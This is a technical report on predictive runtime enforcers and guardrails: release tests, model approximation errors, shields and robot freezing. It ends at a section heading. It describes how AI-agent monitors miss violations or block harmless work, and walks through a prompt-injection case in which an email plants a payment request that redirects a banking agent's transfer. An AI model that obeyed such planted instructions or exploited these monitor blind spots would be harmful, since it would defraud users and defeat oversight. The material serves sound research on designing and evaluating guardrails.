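# When predictive enforcers have the wrong model of the system they monitor

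## What a predictive enforcer is and where its model comes from

Runtime enforcement keeps a running system within a policy. A separate component, the enforcer, receives each action before it takes effect and can block, delay or change it. Some firewalls work this way, as do many of the guardrails that developers put around AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a button or querying a database. A predictive enforcer also uses a model of how the run could continue. This makes it more capable than an enforcer without a model, but it also adds a new way to fail, because models of real systems are rarely exact.

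Much of the vocabulary comes from security research of the early 2000s. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a program as a source of actions and a run as a finite sequence of them. The prefix is the part of the run that has already happened. A policy here is a set of acceptable runs. Some security policies do not fit this definition. For example, a rule about information leaks may compare one run with others that could have happened, and an enforcer has access to only one. Some enforcers in the theory can only halt the program, while others can drop actions or insert new ones. A good enforcer must be both sound and transparent. Soundness means that its output obeys the policy. Transparency means that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an enforcer that never releases anything is sound.

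A reactive enforcer judges only the prefix and the proposed action. That is enough when the action itself is harmful, as with clicking a phishing link, but not when the harm comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the base environment's Python version to get a project running. The change fixes the immediate problem, so a guardrail that looks only at the current state and action would probably allow it. But it also breaks the package managers and services that depended on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. To stop the change in time, an enforcer needs some representation of its consequences.

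### The running example

Suppose an AI agent can make four database calls: open, write, close and quit. The policy is that after every open, a close must come before the agent quits. The run open, write, close, quit obeys the policy. The run open, write, quit violates it, and no later call can fix that. The prefix open, write also violates the policy as it stands, because no close has come yet, but a later close would fix it.

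Without a model, an enforcer can hold back the open until the close arrives and then release the whole batch. But the agent cannot write until the database has responded to the open, so the close never arrives, and the enforcer and the agent wait forever. Alternatively, the enforcer can release every action before the quit and block the quit itself, which would make the violation permanent. The connection then stays open unless the agent closes it, so the output may still violate the policy.

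An enforcer with good grounds to expect the close could release the open at once. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a program must close its resources before it exits and a preprocessing step has inserted a close at every exit point. They prove that an enforcer that can only halt the program can allow temporarily illegal prefixes without holding back any actions, provided that either every possible continuation repairs an illegal prefix or none does, and the enforcer can always tell which. It lets the program continue in the first case and halts it in the second. It cannot handle prefixes that some continuations repair and others do not.

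### The release test

Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Runtime Enforcement*, deal with those mixed prefixes by allowing the enforcer to wait. Their framework takes two sets of finite action sequences. The policy φ is the set of acceptable sequences. The model ψ is the set of complete runs that the system could produce. The enforcer is a function E, which takes the sequence σ received so far and returns the part of it released so far. Writing σ ≼ σ′ for "σ is a prefix of σ′", E has to satisfy four conditions:

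- Soundness: for every σ in ψ, E(σ) is either empty or in φ.
- Transparency: E(σ) ≼ σ for every σ, and E(σ) = σ whenever σ is in φ. The enforcer may hold actions back, but it cannot insert, drop or reorder them.
- Monotonicity: if σ ≼ σ′, then E(σ) ≼ E(σ′). The enforcer cannot take back what it has released.
- Urgency: E(σ) = σ whenever every continuation of σ that the model allows satisfies the policy at some point.

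The model does its work in the urgency condition. Spelled out, the test on σ is:

for every c with σ·c ∈ ψ, there is some c′ ≼ c with σ·c′ ∈ φ.

The enforcer therefore releases a prefix that currently violates the policy if every modelled continuation satisfies the policy at some later point. What happens after that point does not matter yet, because the enforcer will test those actions in turn. The second half of transparency follows from urgency, because a sequence already in φ passes with an empty c′. When ψ contains every possible sequence, the scheme reduces to ordinary, non-predictive enforcement.

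The framework covers regular languages, which means that a finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in φ and another accepts exactly those in ψ. Call them A_φ and A_ψ. For the database policy, A_φ needs three states: "clear" (no connection is open), "pending" (a connection is open) and "broken" (the agent has quit with a connection open). Only "clear" is accepting. The test then becomes a mechanical check:

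1. Copy A_φ and redirect every transition out of an accepting state back to that same state. The copy, B_φ, accepts a sequence that satisfied the policy at any point, whatever came later.
2. Swap the accepting and non-accepting states of B_φ. This gives its complement, B̄_φ, which accepts exactly the sequences that never satisfy the policy at any point.
3. Form the product A_ψ × B̄_φ, an automaton that runs both side by side and accepts only what both accept. From the current pair of states, it accepts the continuations that the model allows and that never reach φ.
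4. After each new action, update the current states of A_ψ and A_φ and check whether the product accepts anything from there. If it accepts nothing, release the action along with everything in the buffer. Otherwise add the action to the buffer.

The second step must use the complement of B_φ. If the product used B_φ itself, an empty result would mean that no modelled continuation ever satisfies the policy, which is a reason to block.

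Suppose ψ contains the runs in which the agent opens, writes one or more times, closes and quits. After the open, A_φ is in "pending", and every run left in the model leads from there to "clear". The product accepts nothing, so the enforcer releases the open immediately. The database answers, the agent writes, and no call has to wait. If ψ contains just one more run, "open, write, quit", the product accepts the continuation "write, quit" after the open, so the enforcer holds the open back and the agent doesn't get its connection.

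The original example in Pinisetty and colleagues concerns file formats. A program writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and each string must end in "!" or "?". Without a model, the enforcer has to buffer every letter until an end mark arrives. If the model contains only strings of three letters followed by "!", the enforcer can write each letter to disk as soon as it arrives. Another model falls between these cases: if the second letter is "a", the third is also "a" and the end mark may be missing. With this model, the enforcer has to hold the first letter until the second arrives, when it either releases both or keeps holding them.

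The enforcer needs little computation while the system runs, because its designer can compute the emptiness check in advance for every pair of states and store the answers in a table. Each action then requires only a constant-time lookup. Pinisetty and colleagues also verified their results in the proof assistant Isabelle. A longer 2017 version, also titled *Predictive runtime enforcement*, discusses an extension to policies about timing.

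The framework helps only with policies that a run can violate for a while and then satisfy. Pinisetty and colleagues point out that knowing ψ brings no advantage for a policy of the form "this must never happen", because the enforcer never has a reason to buffer anything. Guardrails for AI agents do use prediction for such policies, but with a different kind of model. The set ψ describes which actions the system may take next, while a world model like Chen and colleagues' describes what an action will do to its environment, where even an action that no rule mentions can cause harm. Agent guardrails use prediction mostly to block actions sooner, whereas an enforcer uses ψ mostly to release them sooner.

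In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) describe a monitor that uses the same method to predict whether a property will be satisfied or violated, and that reports its verdicts without blocking actions. Its verdict on a prefix is "true" if every modelled continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every one violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. They try it on a rover that inspects a nuclear store and has to turn back and abort when it measures high radiation. After such a reading, the monitor can report that the mission will not complete before the rover aborts. They state that these verdicts are conditional on the model and do not anticipate failures that it leaves out.

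### Two ways for a model to be wrong

The same condition is easy to overlook in the soundness guarantee, which covers only runs σ that are in ψ. In the earlier model, the agent always closes. If the real agent opens, writes and then quits, the enforcer releases the open and the write because every run in the model includes a close. It then releases the quit as well, because no run in the model begins this way and the test holds vacuously. The soundness proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this run. Whether it covers the runs that matter depends on the model, which the enforcement theory takes as given.

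Let R be the set of runs that the system can produce. A model ψ overapproximates the system if it contains all of R and also some runs that cannot happen (R ⊊ ψ). It underapproximates the system if it contains only runs in R but not all of them (ψ ⊊ R). The enforcer's blocking rule determines which of these errors does harm.

A model can include runs that never happen and also omit runs that do. Suppose the real agent never writes more than three times per connection, and occasionally quits straight after a failed write. A model that allows any number of writes, followed by a close and a quit, includes runs with four writes, which never happen, and omits the run with the failed write, which does. Neither the model's set of runs nor the agent's contains the other. This is probably normal for models of complicated systems, so "cautious" or "permissive" describes a tendency of the model more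 than a property one can rely on.

### Sources of models

The easiest model to obtain is one that already exists. Ferrando and colleagues reuse a description of the rover from their earlier work, written in CSP, a notation for the order in which processes may perform events. Like most design documents, it describes correct behaviour, which is why such models tend to underapproximate. For example, a specification of how the agent closes its connections is unlikely to include a crash after a write. In *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a working-group report on runtime verification, Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) warn that an implementation may behave slightly differently from its model, and that the model may rest on assumptions about the environment that fail in use.

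Static analysis derives a model from program code without running it. Most interesting questions about what a program will do are undecidable, so the analysis has to approximate, and an analysis built for verification usually keeps every path that it cannot rule out. Ahrendt and colleagues describe the resulting overapproximation as a system with more runs but fewer states, which reduces the computation needed for the checks. Chabot, Khoury and Tawbi (2009), in *Generating In-Line Monitors for Rabin Automata*, prove that an enforcer which can only halt a program is strictly more powerful when it considers that program's possible runs than when it considers all sequences of actions. For AI agents, this gain may be small. Static analysis can reach the code around the language model, but the language model's output determines the next call, so a careful analysis has to assume that any available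 call could be next. That pushes ψ towards the set of all sequences, where prediction adds nothing.

Another option is to learn the model from records of past runs. Researchers in process mining, the field that reconstructs business processes from event logs, have studied how this can go wrong. *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021) works through a log of 66 runs made up of six distinct sequences. A simple algorithm drops the two rarest sequences, makes a node for every remaining action, and draws an arrow from x to y wherever y came directly after x. The resulting graph fits 60 of the 66 runs, but not the six that were dropped, five in which the action b occurs three times in a row and one with a double d. The graph also allows runs that aren't in the log. One of the frequent sequences has a double e, so the graph has an arrow from e to itself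 and allows any number of e's in a row. In a database log, the rare runs could well be the ones in which the agent quit without closing.

Process mining has separate scores for the two errors. Recall, or fitness, is the share of the observed behaviour that the model allows, and precision is the share of the model's behaviour that the log contains. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (2017) describes precision measures as quantifying how much a model "overapproximates the behavior seen in an event log". Both scores compare the model with the log, so a model with perfect recall can still leave out behaviour that is possible in the real process but did not occur during recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2020) notes that the true process behind the log is often unknown.

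Logs can also supply probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each state of an agent to a list of yes-or-no facts and counts how often one state followed another. In its example of a household agent, 31 of the 184 transitions from "in the kitchen with the stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%. A plain count gives probability zero to any transition missing from the log, so sparse or biased data can make a reachable state appear unreachable, which is again underapproximation. Reducing states to a few facts can cause overapproximation, because it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another and produce a path that the agent would never take.

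The newest source is a language model. Chen and colleagues give one the current screen, the candidate action, the recent steps and the safety policies, and it describes in ordinary prose the action's immediate effect and longer-term consequences. There is no set ψ to inspect, so the two kinds of approximation apply only loosely. A serious weakness is that the model can fail to predict dangerous futures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven models as predictors and found that a model could have respectable overall accuracy and still miss many risky cases, often more at longer horizons. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes a more limited role, in which a language model suggests likely continuations and the enforcement stays formal. This protects the logic of the release test but not its input. If the suggestions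 omit the run in which the agent quits without closing, an exact emptiness check on them will still release the open.

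## How the blocking rule decides which model error does harm

If an enforcer releases an action only when every modelled future is good, extra futures in the model cause spurious blocks and missing futures let violations through. A common summary of these errors describes only this case. The effects are reversed for an enforcer that blocks an action only when every modelled future is bad, so extra futures let violations through and missing futures cause spurious blocks.

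### The two rules

Let C(σ) be the set of continuations that the model ψ allows after the prefix σ, so that C(σ) = {c : σ·c ∈ ψ}. Call a continuation good if the run satisfies the policy at some point along it, and let G(σ) be the set of all good continuations, whether or not the model contains them. The two rules are:

- All-futures rule: release σ exactly when C(σ) ⊆ G(σ), and block it otherwise.
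- No-good-future rule: block σ exactly when C(σ) ∩ G(σ) = ∅, and release it otherwise.

The urgency condition of Pinisetty and colleagues is the all-futures rule, with a buffer for actions that fail it. An enforcer using the no-good-future rule would act on the rover monitor's "false" verdict, which the monitor currently only reports. In the runs with a dangerous radiation reading, Ferrando and colleagues found that the monitor ruled out mission completion two events before the rover aborted. They list enforcement based on such negative verdicts as future work.

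As long as the model contains at least one continuation of the prefix, the two rules differ only when some modelled futures are good and others are bad. If the model contains every possible sequence, the rules become the two enforcers that were possible without a model in the database example. The all-futures rule holds back the open, and the no-good-future rule blocks only the quit.

If adding runs to the model enlarges C(σ) to C′(σ), the set G(σ) stays the same, because it depends only on the policy. If C′(σ) ⊆ G(σ), then C(σ) ⊆ G(σ), but the converse can fail. The all-futures enforcer therefore releases at most what it released before. If C′(σ) ∩ G(σ) is empty, then so is C(σ) ∩ G(σ), but the converse can fail here too. The no-good-future enforcer therefore blocks at most what it blocked before. "All are good" and "none is good" both concern every modelled future, so a larger set makes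 each harder to satisfy. This reduces releases in the first case and blocks in the second, because "all are good" leads to a release and "none is good" leads to a block.

### Four cases on one prefix

An agent proposes to open a connection, and the enforcer applies the all-futures rule. If the real agent always closes its connections but the model also contains the run "open, quit", one modelled future is bad, so the enforcer holds back a harmless open. If the real agent sometimes quits straight after opening but the model omits this, every modelled future includes a close, so the enforcer releases the open, and the agent may then quit without closing the connection.

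Suppose the enforcer uses the no-good-future rule and the agent has lost its permission to close connections. Every real run that opens one now violates the policy, so with an exact model the enforcer would block the open. If the model still contains "open, close, quit", the enforcer finds one good future and releases the open. It will block the quit later, but by then the agent has an open connection it cannot close. In the opposite case, the agent normally closes its connections, but the developers learned the model from a week of logs in which a fault stopped every close. The model contains no good future, so the enforcer blocks a harmless open.

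| Rule | Error in the model | Decision on "open" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-futures | Contains an impossible "open, quit" | Block | Spurious block |
| All-futures | Omits a real "open, quit" | Release | Missed violation |
| No-good-future | Contains an impossible "open, close" | Release | Missed violation |
| No-good-future | Omits a real "open, close" | Block | Spurious block |

Many model errors do not change the enforcer's decisions. The all-futures test depends only on whether the model contains a bad future, so mistakes about good futures do not affect it. The no-good-future test depends only on whether the model contains a good future. The earlier model allows any number of writes before the close, but the real agent never writes more than three times and occasionally quits after a failed write. The impossible runs with four writes are harmless under both rules. The model also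 lacks the run in which the agent quits after a failed write, and this omission causes the all-futures rule to miss a violation. It makes no difference under the no-good-future rule, because the enforcer would release the open even with an exact model.

That last case also shows that the blocking rule can cause mistakes even when the model is exact. If the agent closes in most runs and quits early in a few, the all-futures enforcer holds back the open in every run, even when the close would have come. The no-good-future enforcer releases it in every run, even when no close comes. An overapproximating model does make one kind of decision reliable under each rule. The all-futures enforcer releases an action only if every real future is good, and the no-good-future enforcer blocks one only if no real future is good.

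Some world models predict only one outcome for each action. The two rules then make the same decisions, because "all are good" and "at least one is good" mean the same thing when there is only one future. A wrong prediction adds a future that will not happen and omits the one that will. This causes a spurious block if the predicted outcome is bad and the real one is good, and a missed violation if the predicted outcome is good and the real one is bad.

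The rules also behave differently once a run has left the model, because C(σ) is then empty. The all-futures enforcer releases the action because the empty set is a subset of G(σ), while the no-good-future enforcer blocks it because the empty set has no elements in common with G(σ). So the all-futures rule, normally the stricter of the two, allows every action outside the model. This is why the enforcer in the earlier example released "open, write, quit" when its model contained only runs with a close. A no-good-future enforcer would have correctly blocked that quit, but it would also have blocked any harmless call that the model omitted.

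### What predictive verdicts require of the model

Research on monitoring defines both tests together. Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* gives a predictive meaning to policies in linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of infinite runs such as "every request eventually receives an answer". As with the rover monitor, the verdict is "true", "false" or, when some modelled continuations satisfy the policy and others violate it, "?". The definition requires that L(P) ⊆ L(P̂), where P is the program, P̂ is the model and L stands for the set of runs, so the model has to be exact or overapproximate the program.

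As long as the run stays within the model, the two blocking rules differ only in how they treat "?". The all-futures rule blocks on it and the no-good-future rule releases. Extra futures can turn a correct "true" or "false" into "?", which makes the all-futures enforcer block some actions it should release and the no-good-future enforcer release some it should block. They cannot turn "true" into "false" or "false" into "true" as long as the model includes the real futures. Missing futures can turn a correct "?" into an unjustified "true" or "false". An unjustified "true" makes the all-futures enforcer release an action that may end in a violation. An unjustified "false" makes the no-good-future enforcer block an action that could have ended well.

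An exact model would give the most informative verdicts, but Leucker points out that the monitor would have to determine whether all the program's runs satisfy the policy before the program takes a step. This is the model-checking problem, which runtime methods are partly meant to avoid. A model containing all sequences requires little computation but gives the same verdicts as a monitor with no model. Designers can choose a model between these extremes. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows exponentially with the size of the model and doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

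Static analysis usually meets this requirement, while design documents often do not. The definition also gives no useful verdict for a prefix outside the model, where the conditions for "true" and "false" both hold because there are no continuations to check. Leucker's later slides, *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, add a fourth verdict for such prefixes. Ferrando and colleagues similarly check each event against the model first and return "reject" if the run has left it. They stress that "reject" means only that the assumptions behind the prediction no longer apply, not that the system has violated the policy.

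### Shields, where the environment also moves

So far, this report has treated a future as a single sequence, without distinguishing who chooses each part. This is too crude for policies such as "the car must never go over the cliff". Almost any action has some continuation in which the agent later does something dangerous, so an enforcer that required every continuation to be safe would block nearly everything. But the enforcer can block the dangerous action later, so it must determine now whether it can keep the run safe from this point on, whatever the environment does.

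A shield is an enforcer that answers this question. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. Its designer computes it in advance:

1. Write the policy as an automaton whose states are either safe or unsafe.
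2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that describes how the environment can respond to actions. It may be very coarse, but it has to allow everything that the real environment can do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment picks the next observation, and then the controlled side picks an action.
4. Find the winning region W. Start with all safe states, then remove every state in which some observation leaves no action that leads to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes.
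5. At runtime, allow an action only if it leads to a state in W.

Step 4 contains both "all" and "some". The controlled side needs some action that works against all moves of the environment.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at the maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit before the valve may close again.

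In this example, errors about the environment have the same effects as under the all-futures rule. If the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, the tank can take in at most 3 litres before the valve closes, so the shield blocks an opening at 95 litres unnecessarily. If the inflow can instead reach 3 litres per second, an opening at 93 litres can raise the level to 102 and overflow the tank. Errors about the controlled side have the opposite effects. If the valve sometimes jams open for two extra seconds, the model includes a move that the controlled side doesn't always have, closing the valve on time, and an opening at 93 litres can raise the level to 103. If the model leaves out an emergency drain that the controlled side could use, the shield blocks openings that the drain would have made safe.

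A cautious model for a shield therefore overstates what the environment can do and understates what the controlled side can do. Adding options for both sides does not make a model cautious, because including an emergency drain that doesn't exist is as dangerous as omitting a burst of inflow that can happen.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, relative to the abstraction, their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. The proof of minimal interference shows that every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. That environment may not be the real one, so the shield can still produce spurious blocks. If the real environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what they call a paradise state, which counts as a win for the controlled side whatever happens next. The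 shield then allows all actions, just as the all-futures rule does when no continuations remain. They justify this by saying that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction.

The user still has to build the abstraction. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard training software, and describes the environment model as the main remaining requirement. The library also accepts probabilistic models, and for these the shield compares each action's risk with a threshold. A user who wants a worst-case guarantee can replace chance events with choices by an adversary, which is one way to overstate what the environment can do. The user also has to write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. A mistake in this function can do the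 same damage as a mistake in the model, because the shield then looks up its decision for the wrong state.

### Cautious models of games

Computer scientists call the formal version of this asymmetry alternating simulation. de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, describe it informally as a relation that increases one player's possible moves and decreases the other's. Control engineers often use a special case, the feedback refinement relation. Let H map each real state x to a state H(x) of the abstraction. Write U(x) for the inputs available in the real state, δ(x, u) for the set of states that can follow input u, and U′ and δ′ for the same things in the abstraction. As *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines it, the relation holds if, for every real state x:

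- U′(H(x)) ⊆ U(x), so the abstraction offers no input that the real system lacks.
- H(δ(x, u)) ⊆ δ′(H(x), u) for every u in U′(H(x)), so the abstraction includes every real outcome of the inputs it offers.

If both conditions hold, a controller that meets its specification on the abstraction also works on the real system.

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) introduced the relation and a way to build such abstractions for physical systems. The method covers the state space with boxes. For each box and input, it computes an outer bound on where the system could go next, including the effects of disturbances, and treats every box that this bound touches as a possible successor. The method needs equations for the system and limits on the disturbances, so its guarantee depends on those limits being correct. Reissig and colleagues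 tried it on path planning for a vehicle and on an aircraft landing. They also note that an abstraction's usefulness in practice depends on how tight the approximation is.

A loose approximation can hide most of what the controlled side could achieve. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) builds abstractions by grouping the states of a game into clusters. The controlled side can move from one cluster to another only if every state in the first has a move into the second, whereas the environment needs only one such state. The controlled side can guarantee in the real game any reward that it can guarantee in the abstract one, but the reverse does not hold. In an example with eleven states, it can secure an average reward of 0.7 in the real game but only 0.15 in one of its abstractions. An enforcer whose model had such a gap would block actions unnecessarily.

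Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the gap step by step. When the controlled side cannot reach its goal in the abstract game, their algorithm checks whether the environment's winning strategy would also work in the real game. If not, it splits the clusters responsible and solves the game again. This avoids detail the decision does not need, but it requires the real game for comparison, so it can repair an abstraction that is too coarse but not a detailed model that was wrong from the start.

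For single sequences, one overapproximating model keeps both "true" and "false" verdicts correct, but in a game the right abstraction depends on the blocking rule. An abstraction that weakens the controlled side can prove that this side can keep the run safe. However, if the controlled side loses in the abstraction, it may still be able to win in reality. An enforcer that blocks only when a violation is unavoidable therefore needs the opposite abstraction, one that overstates the controlled side's options and understates the environment's.

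de Alfaro and colleagues avoid having to choose by recording two kinds of moves for both players. Roughly, a may-move is available in at least one of the real states that an abstract state represents, and a must-move is available in all of them. A player who can win with must-moves, even when the opponent may use any may-move, can also win in the real game. This again gives three possible results. The controlled side can certainly keep the run safe, the environment can certainly force a violation, or the abstraction is too coarse to settle the matter. In that unsettled case, an enforcer following the game version of the all-futures rule blocks the action, and one following the game version of the no-good-future rule releases it.

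## Spurious blocks and paralysis when the model allows too many futures

Under the all-futures rule, one bad future that the model allows but the system cannot reach is enough to cause a spurious block. A single block may only cause a delay, but blocks accumulate over a long task, and in some situations they stop the system completely.

### How extra futures become blocks

Models often allow extra futures because their abstraction leaves out a relevant detail. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice and the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, someone has planted a payment request in an email, and the money goes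 to an account that appears only in that email. A model that records only the type of each call puts both runs in the same state just before the transfer. From that state the money could go to the supplier or to the attacker, so an all-futures enforcer blocks both transfers.

Adding the payee's history to the state separates the two runs. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with a monitor that checks only past events, but merged states affect it in the same way. One rule raised an alarm on any transfer without an earlier approval. A narrower rule raised an alarm on such transfers only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The narrower rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs that raised alarms from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks caught from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so the improvement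 amounts to five runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many language models, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms.

Prediction over a longer period also adds futures. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the calculation for a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter describes its uncertainty about a pedestrian with a covariance matrix Σ. New measurements reduce this uncertainty, but there are no measurements of the future, so at each predicted step

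Σₜ₊₁ = A Σₜ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ.

Here A describes how the pedestrian's state changes from one step to the next, W is the covariance of random changes in the motion, and F describes how those changes affect the state. The last term adds new uncertainty at every step. In one dimension with A = F = 1, the variance grows by W per step. If W is 0.04 m² and the pedestrian's current position is known exactly, the predicted position 25 steps ahead has a standard deviation of 1 metre. An enforcer that keeps a robot two standard deviations from the expected position on either side then treats a strip 4 metres wide as occupied, which is enough to close most corridors. If the pedestrian's speed is uncertain too, the strip widens faster.

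A shorter horizon reduces this growth, but the robot then reacts late. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed horizon suits every crowd, so their robot adjusts its horizon to how cooperative the nearby people seem. In their simulations it ran out of time in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.8% to 8.0% for the strongest competing method, which they describe as overly cautious. However, their robot came too close to pedestrians roughly twice as often, so it probably gained some of its speed by passing closer to people. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the system's other new parts.

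Sampling more futures for each action makes real dangers easier to find, but under the all-futures rule it also makes the enforcer block more harmless actions. Suppose an enforcer samples ten futures per action, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a violation that would not really happen. The enforcer then blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of harmless actions. This percentage is much higher if a weak world model often predicts harm wrongly.

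### How single blocks add up

If an enforcer wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability p, and the errors are independent, a task of n actions runs without a block with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that seem low for one action can be high for a task:

| False alarm rate per action | 50 actions without a block | 200 actions without a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.4% | 82% | 45% |
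| 2% | 36% | 2% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 0.01% |

The 0.4% row corresponds to a system in use, the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which a classifier decides which actions to allow. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a second-hand account of Anthropic's tests, gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests from inside the company. If every action went through the classifier, about one in five 50-action tasks would have at least one spurious block.

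The formula takes a rate per action, but many evaluations give a rate per run. *Tether* (2026), which presents a rule-based monitor for coding agents, measured false alarm rates of 9.7% for auto mode in its default configuration and 3.5% when the classifier also received the policy's rules. These rates already cover whole recorded runs, so compounding them again would be a mistake. A rate of 0.4% per action would compound to about 9.5% over a run of 25 actions, close to the 9.7% for default auto mode, although the two tests used different tasks.

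Independence is also a strong assumption. In the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues studied, alarms occurred in 79.2% of harmless banking runs but only 11.1% of harmless travel runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve payments. Suppose the average error rate is 2% per action, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, where the rate is 20%. Then 90% of tasks run without any block, compared with 36% in the table. The remaining tasks have almost no chance of getting through 50 actions, so an enforcer with a low average error rate can still make one kind of work practically impossible.

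What a block costs depends on what happens after it:

- Delay: the enforcer holds the action until later events rule out the bad futures, and then releases it.
- Deadlock: those later events depend on the blocked action, as the close depends on the open in the database example.
- Loop: the agent revises its proposal after each block, and the enforcer blocks the new version for the same reason. The agent stays busy without making progress.
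- Full halt: the enforcer blocks every action that would make progress, including those the agent has not yet tried.

The table counts all of these equally, although a delay may last a second and a deadlock may end the task. Randomness in the enforcer can turn a permanent block into a delay. *Tether* observes that auto mode can give different verdicts on the same run, so a blocked action, whether harmless or harmful, may pass on a second attempt.

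### The freezing robot problem

The best-studied example of a complete halt comes from robotics. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe when a crowd is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a safe path typically exists. The planner acts as a predictive enforcer on the robot's own movements because it rejects paths that it predicts pedestrians might cross.

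Trautman and Krause argued that sharper predictions of each pedestrian, which earlier researchers had tried, would not solve the problem. In his thesis, Trautman supposes that the planner knows every pedestrian's path exactly and must find a route through the space left free. The area is fixed, so as the crowd grows, the free space fills up and the planner's cost function rises without limit even for the best route. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it spreads each pedestrian's predicted position over more of the area. The planner can also fail in a sparse crowd. If a few people walk shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, the planner finds no gap between them, even if they would willingly let the robot through.

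These predictions describe where people would go if the robot had no influence on them. They include futures in which the robot moves forward and nobody steps aside, but none in which people make room. Like a shield's cautious model, they overstate what the environment can do, so in a dense crowd the robot may have no permitted move except to stay still.

Trautman and Krause instead predicted the robot and the people together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, begins with a separate probability distribution over the path of each person and of the robot. It multiplies these together, and then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair at each moment:

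1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect reaches, and α sets its strength. When they are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. When d is zero, it is 1 − α, so with α = 0.99 a joint future in which two paths meet keeps only a hundredth of its weight at that moment. The remaining probability lies mostly on futures in which everyone adjusts a little. The robot follows its own part of the most probable joint future and plans again as new observations arrive. If a person does not make way, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around. Trautman also considered a model in which people always yield to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

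Trautman tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs that also covered other planners and human remote control. A planner with similar predictions of individuals but no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version, so that version did not make progress by taking more risks. The noncooperative planner was less safe partly because an overcautious robot does not always stop. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make way took such a wide detour that it hit a wall. Trautman acknowledges that he followed the robot closely in every run to keep people safe, and that his presence probably influenced the crowd.

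Later researchers have largely accepted the diagnosis. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats that even perfect prediction of individuals does not prevent freezing unless the robot also models cooperation. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction and planning in one optimisation, and reports nearly 7 km of autonomous driving with it. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces freezing by having the robot follow groups of pedestrians who are going its way. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) reports a laboratory test in which a robot navigated no better with a state-of-the-art motion predictor than by assuming that everyone keeps walking at constant velocity.

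People do not always cooperate, though. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants work in pairs, building block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between them. They scored how much the robot and the participants each moved to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving towards one. At the American site, the robot averaged 0.03 and the participants −0.04. At the French site, which used a much larger robot, the averages were 0.18 and 0.02. People often ignored the smaller robot and reached around it, and it sometimes became stuck near its goals. More accurate predictions did not make the people and the robot more productive. Whether people make room therefore seems to depend on the place and the robot. Where they don't, a cooperative model leaves out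 futures that actually happen, and the robot may drive forward because it wrongly expects a gap to open.

### Guards that block when data has changed

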